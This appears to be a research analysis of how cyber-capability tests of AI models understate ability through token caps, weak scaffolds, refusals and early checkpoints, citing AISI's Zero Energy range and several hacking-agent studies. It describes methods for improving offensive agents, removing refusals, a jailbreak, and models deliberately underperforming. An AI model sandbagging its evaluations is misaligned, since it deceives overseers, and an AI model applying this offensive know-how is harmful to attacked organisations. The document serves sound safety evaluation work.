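In July, AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A safety team that saw only the figure from the smaller budget would conclude that a frontier model can reliably do about 2 hours of work, when with the larger budget it can do nearly two working days' worth.

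The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a horizon's doubling time from four months to two and a half. The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap holds back their results more than those of earlier models. However, the estimate rests on few models, and not every pair shows a strong effect. At the smaller budget, the frontier model's horizon of 2 hours is three times the other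 model's 40 minutes, and at the larger budget the ratio rises only to 3.5.

Work by McFadyen and colleagues supports the link between newer models and larger gains. They analysed AISI's results on 71 CTFs for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Once they had begun to solve tasks, newer models had steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between steepness and release date (1 would be a perfect match). Newer models mostly gained by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens for the CTFs they could solve, which partly offsets the problem with fixed caps.

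All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar for "still improving". They took the gain over the second half of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase in tokens:

(success at cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as still rising if this rate was at least one percentage point. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to meet that threshold. The result therefore shows that no model had clearly reached its limit, but it is weak evidence of how much higher any of them would have gone.

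On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had got as far as it could, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

### Where extra tokens add little

On some tasks outside hacking, success stops improving early as the token budget grows. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice against criteria that physicians wrote, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues ran levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. A model giving medical advice can't test its answer the way a model attacking a server can test an exploit by running it.

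Scores on two software benchmarks also rose little when token budgets exceeded those that testers already use. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks through the command line, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. These results seem to conflict with AISI's July post, which reported a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

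The figures cover different parts of the same curves. AISI measured the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, most of which lies below the largest budgets in common use. McFadyen and colleagues counted only the gain above those budgets. Commonly used budgets range from 473,000 to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and from 932,000 to 7.3 million on TerminalBench. What a tester misses by stopping at one of these budgets ranges from almost nothing at the top to most of the gain AISI found at the bottom.

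Gains should also be judged against the size of the token increase. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench took only 37% more tokens. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, so the score was still rising considerably. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about one point.

The way the failed runs ended helps explain the difference. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. When the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, about 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench used up all their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the failures on SWE-Bench Pro came from models that had stopped producing new answers, so a larger budget would have done little to help. Testers can check any hacking test the same way, by counting how many failed runs reached the cap.

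In the cyber runs, the models always learned whether they had completed the task. Such feedback can greatly affect how much a model gains from extra tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and nine when it did not. Feedback is more realistic in cyber tests than in most others, because a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked. But an intruder searching for one valuable document may not know when to stop looking, and could make poorer use of a large token budget than the cyber curves suggest.

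### One long attempt or several short ones

Testers with a fixed total budget have to choose between more attempts and longer ones. Running more attempts reduces the chance of missing a rare success, but longer attempts are each more likely to succeed, and some tasks can't be completed in a short attempt. With 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, a tester could run one full-length attempt or ten attempts of 10 million tokens each. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all ten short attempts would almost certainly fail.

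McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. Ten runs did better only once the total reached between 5 million and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those totals, the individual runs were too short to make much progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model only has to answer a question, ten runs did better from about 219,000 tokens.

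The advantage of splitting a budget into short runs also shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the three newest models in the comparison did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison on hacking tasks, but an attack on a network resembles the command-line tasks more than the exam questions, because each step builds on what the last one changed. A tester who splits a limited budget into many short attempts may therefore see many failures and learn little about what an attacker could do in one long run.

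### Zero Energy, a range that took models hours or days

By the end of 2026, the length of a single run had become a practical problem. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range to date, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted path to the goal, so nobody knew in advance how an attack would succeed.

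AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate use, management and research. Its administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software monitors each machine for signs of attack. A model starts on a computer connected to this network, with hacking tools but no passwords. It has to recover the password hash of the research group's main administrator account. This hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts in place of the password. AISI gave the models this objective, but no hints or internet access.

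GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. AISI left that run out of the success rate, which is reasonable because the interruption was accidental. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

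GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. All 11 of GPT-6 Astra's runs succeeded, and since the median is the sixth fastest, at least six took 42.6 hours or more. A 40-hour limit would have cut its successes from 11 to at most five.

Token caps would have had a similar effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. At least six of its 12 runs used 73.1 million tokens or more and would have failed under the 50-million-token cap that AISI uses for CTFs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would buy around 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. Under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses to measure time horizons, the model would probably have failed all 12 times.

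Runs this long are also hard to fit into a test's schedule. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours one after another, but four full days have only 96, so AISI must have run several at once. A tester with only one copy of the simulated network could have fitted in about six runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, or two of GPT-6 Astra. Spending more on tokens would not have allowed more runs without more copies of the network.

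The runs were long partly because the models had to do research. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This work may produce nothing visible for hours, so a tester who judges progress by completed steps could think a run is stuck and stop an attack that would have succeeded.

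### What the Zero Energy result leaves uncertain

The models began the test closer to their goal than AISI had intended. A router misconfiguration let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login details. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect began after an intruder had already got in. Diario TI adds that AISI's own review had missed the error. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test two starting positions, one outside it and one inside.

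The result is therefore evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, and much weaker evidence that they can enter it from outside. If the models had first had to break into the outer machines, their runs would probably have taken longer, and a 40-hour limit would have cut off even more successful attacks. Some runs might have failed altogether.

The range also had no human or AI defenders to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out, only protective software that ran automatically on each machine. This favours long attacks, because every extra hour in a real network gives a security team another chance to notice the intruder. Defenders may therefore impose a time limit of their own. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps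 likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own. Many organisations have no one monitoring their networks at night, so a 15-hour attack may still succeed against them.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-maintained network. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, as was a Windows feature that protects stored login details. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and did not use the cloud services most companies rely on, so it differed from a typical target in ways that could help or hinder an attacker.

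AISI described its findings as a conservative estimate and "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It thought that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. On this range, these changes could hardly raise the success rate, since both models had already solved every completed run, but they might make the attack faster or cheaper. A test that the models always pass cannot measure how they would do against a harder target, which is the more important unknown. The floor also applies only to the conditions of the test, so consistent success from inside an unmonitored network does not guarantee any minimum success rate against a monitored one.

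### A wrong forecast is a different error

According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a range that had taken five months to build. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

AISI's mistake was about models that it had not yet tested, so it was not under-elicitation. When AISI did test the two Astra models on Zero Energy, it gave them enough time and tokens to succeed.

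AISI's forecast was probably wrong partly because capabilities improved faster than it expected. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports AISI's statement that capabilities had exceeded its forecasts throughout 2026, even though it kept revising them upward. AISI may also have overestimated how hard the range was, and the router error made the range easier than the version AISI had made its forecast for.

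Low caps could still have contributed indirectly to the surprise. If AISI based its expectations partly on time horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens, it was extrapolating from a trend that its own later work found to be too shallow. The reports of the forecast do not show that it used those measurements. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol several times its original budget on Zero Energy could help show how much of the surprise came from under-elicitation. If it then solved the range, AISI's earlier tests had missed part of what existing models could do. If it kept failing long after its success curve had flattened, most of the difference would come from the newer models' greater capability.

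## What better scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning add

A larger budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it, and a model can fail a task with one scaffold but solve it with another. Attackers can keep improving their scaffold after the model is released, and if they have the weights, they can also retrain the model.

### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests on finding and exploiting memory errors. No model did very well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, objected that the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or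 revise an answer that was nearly right.

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand published results for the same tests in Naptime, a scaffold that Project Zero had been developing for about a year. They built it on five principles, each of which removes a cause of failure:

- The model has space to reason before it answers, which consistently made its answers more accurate.
- It works interactively, so it can run the program, see how an input fell short and adjust it.
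- It has specialised tools. A code browser finds where a program defines or uses a function, which matters when the code is too long to read at once. A debugger shows the state of the running program, and a Python interpreter does exact calculations.
- Software checks automatically whether the program really crashed, so a confident but false claim doesn't count as a success.
- The model makes several separate attempts, because it was very inefficient at exploring different hypotheses within one attempt.

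Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 0.05 to 0.71 in a single attempt. Twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt brought the score only to 0.20, and all of that was partial credit.

The results on "advanced memory corruption", a harder set of tests, are less clear-cut. The reported top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of the rise came from better measurement. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with the old prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that many of the programs had an unintended and very easy way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the old prompt and 0.55 with Naptime when given 20 attempts. With a single attempt, the scores were closer, at 0.26 and 0.32, so on these tests the scaffold mainly made repeated attempts more productive.

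The weakest models gained little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows after 20 Naptime attempts, compared with 0.19 with the old prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to handle so many tools. But a poor prompt can also make a model look less able than it is. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 until they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, which raised its score to 0.72.

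### Plain agents on high-school exercises

InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of 100 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it attempted, just under 30%. EnIGMA, a later scaffold that gave a model interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research then solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with simple, well-known methods (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

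These percentages exaggerate the differences, because the studies used different models and left out different tasks. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available. If none of EnIGMA's 72 successes were among those 15, it solved 85% of the remaining tasks.

A fairer comparison uses the same model and the same 85 tasks. In the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. In the improved scaffold, it solved 79 with only five. (The 81 came from letting a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan.)

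The changes were mostly small repairs. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut the output of each to 500 characters, so the model lost track of what it had tried. The new one kept the full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. Under the old limit of ten turns, the model often found the flag but had no turn left to submit it. Turtayev and colleagues also installed missing programs that the model had tried to use. Without these programs, a tester would have recorded a failure even though the model had chosen a sensible next step.

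They credit the largest improvement to ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short thought about the latest output before it chooses the next command. They then tested the other changes by undoing them one at a time. The model solved 8 fewer of the 81 tasks with the old way of reading its commands, and 4 fewer with a limit of ten turns. Leaving out either the planning step or the extra programs reduced the number solved by 3. The improvement over the original scaffold therefore came from many changes, and a tester who had made only one or two of them would have seen a much lower score.

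The agent may have answered some of the exercises from memory. When Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit flags without solving the exercises, it got nine right, although seven of those may have been easy. Memorised answers would help GPT-4o in either scaffold, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 43 to 79.

The score rose steadily over several weeks as the team worked on the agent. If the project had ended after the first week, the team would have published a lower score for the same models.

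### Incalmo and attacks on whole networks

A scaffold has to do more in an attack on a network of many machines than in a short exercise. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first tried existing scaffolds on simulated networks and studied why they failed. The best of these scaffolds gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help.

Across the models Singer and colleagues tried in this scaffold, 47% to 90% of tasks were irrelevant to the attack. Models also chose the right step but typed faulty commands, and one bad command could block everything that depended on it. When they got into a machine, they often controlled it through makeshift connections that broke later in the attack. Every output also stayed in the model's context. One command produced over 30,000 characters of file paths, and the researchers think such clutter made it hard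 for the model to keep to a plan.

Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Programs written by people then carry out each action, which removes most of the faulty commands. A database records what the attack has found, so the model can look up facts when it needs them. One service identifies which machines the attacker could reach next, and another maintains reliable connections to machines already under control.

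Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo and the command-line scaffold with Sonnet 4 on 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. An attempt counted as a success if it captured at least one important machine or data file. Incalmo succeeded at least once on 37 networks, and the command-line scaffold on three.

The researchers tested which parts mattered by removing them in turn on ten of the networks. Without the high-level actions, none of ten models succeeded on any network, even though they could still choose from 19 simpler actions. Without the database and the route planner, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

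Much of the system's skill therefore comes from the scaffold. When Singer and colleagues replaced all the conventional programs with agents run by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. Ready-made actions were not enough on their own either. Caldera, an attack tool with more than 1,000 such actions but no language model, failed on the same ten networks as the older scaffolds.

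The figure of 37 out of 40 overstates what Sonnet 4 can do on its own. It is still relevant to risk, because Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code and an attacker could combine it with any capable model. The networks had no defenders and contained only known vulnerabilities, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected targets.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

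Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared scaffolds on a real university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each worked on it for up to ten hours. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but they scored only the first ten.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent divides the work and starts specialised agents, each with instructions written for its task. ARTEMIS can therefore follow up several leads at once, whereas one human professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it, to filter out duplicates and false alarms. ARTEMIS also compacts its context so that it can keep working for hours.

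Four of the scaffolds that attempted the task used GPT-5 throughout. The total score adds up the severity of each finding and how hard it was to discover and exploit.

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Total score on the live network | Valid findings | Cybench exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Not tested |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | 45.9% |
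| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in the ARTEMIS scaffold, two when it ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none when it ran in CyAgent. A second version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, scored 95.2 and came second overall.

Each scaffold had only one scored run, so the difference between six valid findings and four could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring, which rewards technically complex attacks more than ordinary penetration tests do. The agents' run times are stronger evidence. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, so a ten-hour limit instead of a two-hour one would have made no difference to either.

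Incalmo's score of zero shows how much the best choice of scaffold depends on the target. Its fixed sequence of tasks had worked on 37 of 40 simulated networks, but on this network it got stuck in the early scanning phase. A tester who had chosen Incalmo because of its earlier results would have concluded that GPT-5 could find nothing here.

Even ARTEMIS missed flaws that GPT-5 could find. It could not operate graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through one. Lin and colleagues later gave it hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It then found each at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising where to look. A human partner or a better scaffold could supply such hints.

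### Improving an agent for less than $36

In the examples so far, experts designed the improvements. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with computing power alone, without outside help or a stronger model. The team, based mainly at Princeton, tested five methods using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model.

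| Method | What changes | Possible without the weights? | Useful with only one try at the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The number of fresh attempts | Yes | No |
| More turns | The length of each attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | The instructions, which the model rewrites after each failure | Yes | No |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Usually not | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold, which the model rewrites and tests on practice tasks | Yes | Yes |

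Hacking suits these methods because the clear feedback lets an agent sort its successes from its failures without an expert to grade them.

The main test used 36 exercises from InterCode-CTF. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. The computing cost less than $36. Part of the gain came from making several attempts at each exercise, but an attacker can also do this if the target allows repeated attempts.

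Prompt refinement gave the largest gain. After each failure, the model read the record of the attempt and rewrote its own instructions, which takes only one additional step. This worked better than repeating the original prompt, and it reveals a weakness in pass@k. Testers often estimate pass@k from a batch of identical runs. If c of n runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of k runs contains at least one success is

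pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, for example, pass@4 is about 75%. The formula treats the runs as interchangeable, so it leaves out everything an attacker could learn from one failure before the next attempt. Wei and colleagues found no prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement in the seven earlier studies they compared, which included assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American institutes.

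For self-training, the researchers ran the model once on 54 practice exercises, kept the 33 successful runs and trained the model further on those. After five passes through these runs, it did better on the test exercises at every number of attempts they measured. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a practice exercise on the first attempt, but its answers had become less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. An attacker with only one chance might accept less varied answers, but one who could try repeatedly would stop training earlier.

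Whether an attacker can try repeatedly depends on the target. An attacker with a copy of a program on their own computer can reset it and retry as often as they like. A live login page, however, may lock the account after a few failures. The attacker then has to improve the agent beforehand, on copies or practice tasks, which makes self-training and workflow refinement more useful. Both take more computing power to prepare, so under the small budget in this study, the greater risk came from targets the attacker could reset.

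The study is small, and its exercises are easy by current standards. Self-training also needs some successes to learn from, so it offers little for a task that the model never solves. Wei and colleagues did not show that training on 33 successful runs of high-school exercises would help a model take over a company network. But they used simple methods and spent only about $36, and a criminal group could spend $36,000, a thousand times as much.

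### Why this matters most for open-weight models

Attackers can apply most of these methods to a closed model, but only through the developer's service. The developer can watch for suspicious use, block accounts and refuse to train the model on hacking data. The developer loses these controls once people can download the weights. People who download them can train the model in private, share the improved version and combine it with any scaffold.

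A pre-release test of an open-weight model therefore needs to cover the modified versions others could make, as well as the version the developer publishes. Testers can do some of this by fine-tuning the model on successful hacking runs and testing it again. If a few dozen runs and a few hours of computing raise its score considerably, the test of the original version understated the risk.

Gains from better scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning matter more now because open-weight models are closer to the leading closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the strongest models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI tested the open models without specific elicitation, so a modified version could be closer still.

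### Whether the gap is shrinking

Better models may need less help from their scaffolds. Happe and Cito (2026) report in *Cochise* that their research on automated hacking gradually moved from complex scaffolds to simpler ones with stronger models. Their scaffold has 630 lines of code, while the core code of three alternatives has about 1,800 to 9,100. They tested it on a practice network with three Windows domains, which are groups of accounts and machines managed together. Claude Opus 4.7 and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains in three of five runs, and at least one domain in every run.

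This shows that a small scaffold can be enough for a strong model on a poorly maintained network. It doesn't show that a larger one would add nothing, because Happe and Cito did not run the alternatives with the same two models. Cochise also has some structure, with a planner that keeps long-term notes and hands each task to a new agent with an empty context. When they tried mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler scaffold that doesn't divide the work this way, it broke into the network but did not get much further. They caution that this result comes from one pairing of scaffold and model at one point in time.

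Coding research offers similar ideas and has the same gap in evidence. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that each addition to a scaffold brings a smaller gain than the last, but says this still needs testing with a fixed model and fixed tasks. It notes that mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, has reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) likewise starts from the hypothesis that scaffolds matter less for the strongest models. It cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. A newer model that scores 74% in a simple scaffold outperforms the older model in a good scaffold, but this comparison doesn't show how much a good scaffold would improve the newer model's score.

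*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison in hacking. It tested the same model with five scaffolds on 33 exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of professional CTFs. The best two, built on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 each, and the worst solved 7. A system in which agents with four different scaffolds shared their findings solved 19.

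Some of this spread reflects unequal budgets, because the worst scaffold stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns. Most of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the model and that scaffold. But unequal budgets don't easily explain why a scaffold of only about 1,300 lines solved two exercises in 1.5 and 3.5 minutes, while the two leading scaffolds failed them after using up time limits of about 30 minutes and two hours.

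Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model because a leading one would have solved most of the easy exercises in any scaffold, shrinking the differences between scaffolds. This is a reason for caution about claims that scaffolds are losing importance, since no scaffold can add much when a model already solves nearly everything. A harder test might bring the differences back.

GPT-5's results in the study by Lin and colleagues fit this explanation. ARTEMIS and CyAgent differed by about one exercise on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent on the live network. It is reasonable to conclude that a given task needs less scaffolding as models improve, but that the longest attacks still depend on it. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* also cites AISI's finding that scaffolding remained a key factor in advancing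 the frontier. To settle the matter, researchers would need to run an older and a newer model in both a simple and an elaborate scaffold, on attacks that none of the four combinations always completes.

### Testing a new model with last year's scaffold

Keeping an old scaffold unchanged saves developers and institutes work and lets them attribute changes in the score to the model. But its designers built it around the weaknesses of the models they had at the time.

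Checking an old scaffold on short exercises is not enough to justify using it for long attacks. Zhang, Perry and colleagues created CyAgent in 2024 for the benchmark in their paper *Cybench*, where the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later solved 55% with CyAgent, so the old scaffold still showed that models had improved. A tester who compared it with ARTEMIS on Cybench would have found almost no difference and might have kept using it. But on the university network, CyAgent stopped after two hours and made GPT-5 look weaker than every professional in the study.

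Scaffold features that helped older models can hold newer ones back. Trimming outputs or clearing old notes saves space in a small context, but may remove details a newer model could have used. A fixed menu of actions prevents faulty commands, but also stops a model from trying anything else. In AISI's Zero Energy range, the Astra models built and repaired their own tools, which they could not have done in a scaffold that allowed only ready-made actions.

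A newer model may also have learned to work in a different scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested coding models that had been further trained in a particular scaffold, and each did worse in at least one other. The paper warns that scores from the familiar scaffold may exaggerate ability. Safety tests risk underestimating it, because an institute that puts every model into its own scaffold may get a low score from a model that would do better in its developer's. Attackers can use the developer's scaffold, which is often public.

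A scaffold can also become outdated after the test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that developers' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment when training changes a model, for example after a large increase in computing power. If someone publishes a much better scaffold six months after release, such a rule doesn't prompt a retest because the model's weights haven't changed. The old result then stays on record while attackers use the new scaffold.

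Testers can limit the problem by running each new model twice, once in the old scaffold so its score can be compared with those of earlier models, and once in the best scaffold available. They can also run last year's model in this year's scaffold. If its score jumps, last year's test underestimated it. The developer can still add safeguards if the model is closed, but if its weights are public, it is too late to restrict access and testers can only warn defenders.

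## Testers' skill, refusals, early model versions and restricted scope

A test with an up-to-date scaffold and a large token budget can still understate what a model can do. The tester may write a poor prompt, or the model may refuse the task. Testers may also have an earlier version of the model than the one people will use, or the test's rules may exclude methods that an attacker would try.

### What a skilled tester adds

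Testers write the prompt, choose the model's information and tools, and judge why a run failed. Glazunov and Brand nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with a single sentence in the prompt. Writing it took no great expertise, but a tester who had accepted the first score would have mistaken a fault in the prompt for a limit of the model.

Security expertise probably helps more in a long attack, where the model has to choose among many leads. Hints helped ARTEMIS find four flaws it had missed, which gives this some support, but Lin and colleagues already knew where those flaws were. An expert on an unfamiliar network would sometimes send the agent in the wrong direction, so the result is closer to the maximum benefit of guidance than to its usual benefit.

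Expert advice at the start of a run may not be enough. A security expert helped write the prompt for the command-line scaffold that Singer and colleagues tried, but no expert was there to correct the faulty commands and broken connections that came up during the attack.

Testers also benefit from knowing a particular model's strengths. XBOW, an offensive security firm, had ten experts test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, they found the model even better at reading code than at writing it. It missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer with access to source code. A tester who didn't know this and left out the source code would have measured a smaller lead.

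Outside testers often have little chance to learn such things. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Outside testers may still know things that a developer's staff do not. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in national security risks. That is a reason to use several kinds of tester, or even a crowd, since they are less likely to share a blind spot, but it doesn't show how much each kind adds.

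None of these results isolates the tester's skill. Doing so would require giving novices and experts the same number of hours, with and without the same model and scaffold, and also running the model unaided. Comparing novices with and without the model would show what it adds for an amateur criminal. The difference between expert-led and unaided runs would show how far an automated test underestimates what a skilled attacker could do with the model. Lin and colleagues compared professionals with AI agents, but they did not compare the same agent under expert and novice direction.

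### Refusals and tests with safeguards off

Some failures come from a model's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, and they often add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If a model refuses 60% of attempts and succeeds in half of the rest, it scores only 20%.

Testers can find open refusals in the transcripts and count them separately. Partial refusals, in which the model does a milder version of the task without saying so, are easier to mistake for a lack of capability.

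The usual remedy is to test with safeguards off, but "safeguards off" can mean different things. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off developers' cyber classifiers to measure a model's underlying capabilities. The model may still refuse requests, because its training to refuse is separate from the classifiers. Removing those refusals requires training the model further or using a version that was never trained to refuse. Further training might also damage the model's other skills, so testers should compare the altered model with the original on harmless tasks.

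| Version tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Released version, ordinary requests | What can a typical user get the model to do? |
| Released version, with attempts to jailbreak it | What can a determined outsider get it to do? |
| Classifiers off and refusals removed | What could it do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights? |

Capability thresholds call for the test in the last row because they are used to decide which safeguards a model needs. It would be circular for a developer to cite a low score with safeguards on as proof that the model needed none. The last row also describes the ordinary case for an open-weight model, since users can train the refusals away.

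A score with safeguards on is still useful for judging the immediate danger from public users, but it can quickly go out of date, as AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed. Readers will overestimate the danger if they take a score with safeguards off as a description of the public product. AISI stresses that the models in its July test were not commercially available in the configurations it used.

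If testers published scores with and without safeguards for the same tasks, readers could see how much ability the safeguards block. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives one set of scores and does not state whether safeguards were on. The model's successes show that it has certain skills, but readers can't tell how much of them a customer could use with safeguards on. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol with guardrails and, apparently, also without them, which is the access this comparison requires.

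Developers have a reason to limit access to model versions without safeguards, because anyone who broke into a tester's systems might be able to use those versions. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that relates types of access to their risks (RUSI, 2026).

A model might also underperform deliberately without any visible refusal, a possibility for which AISI has evaluated ten detection methods.

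### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

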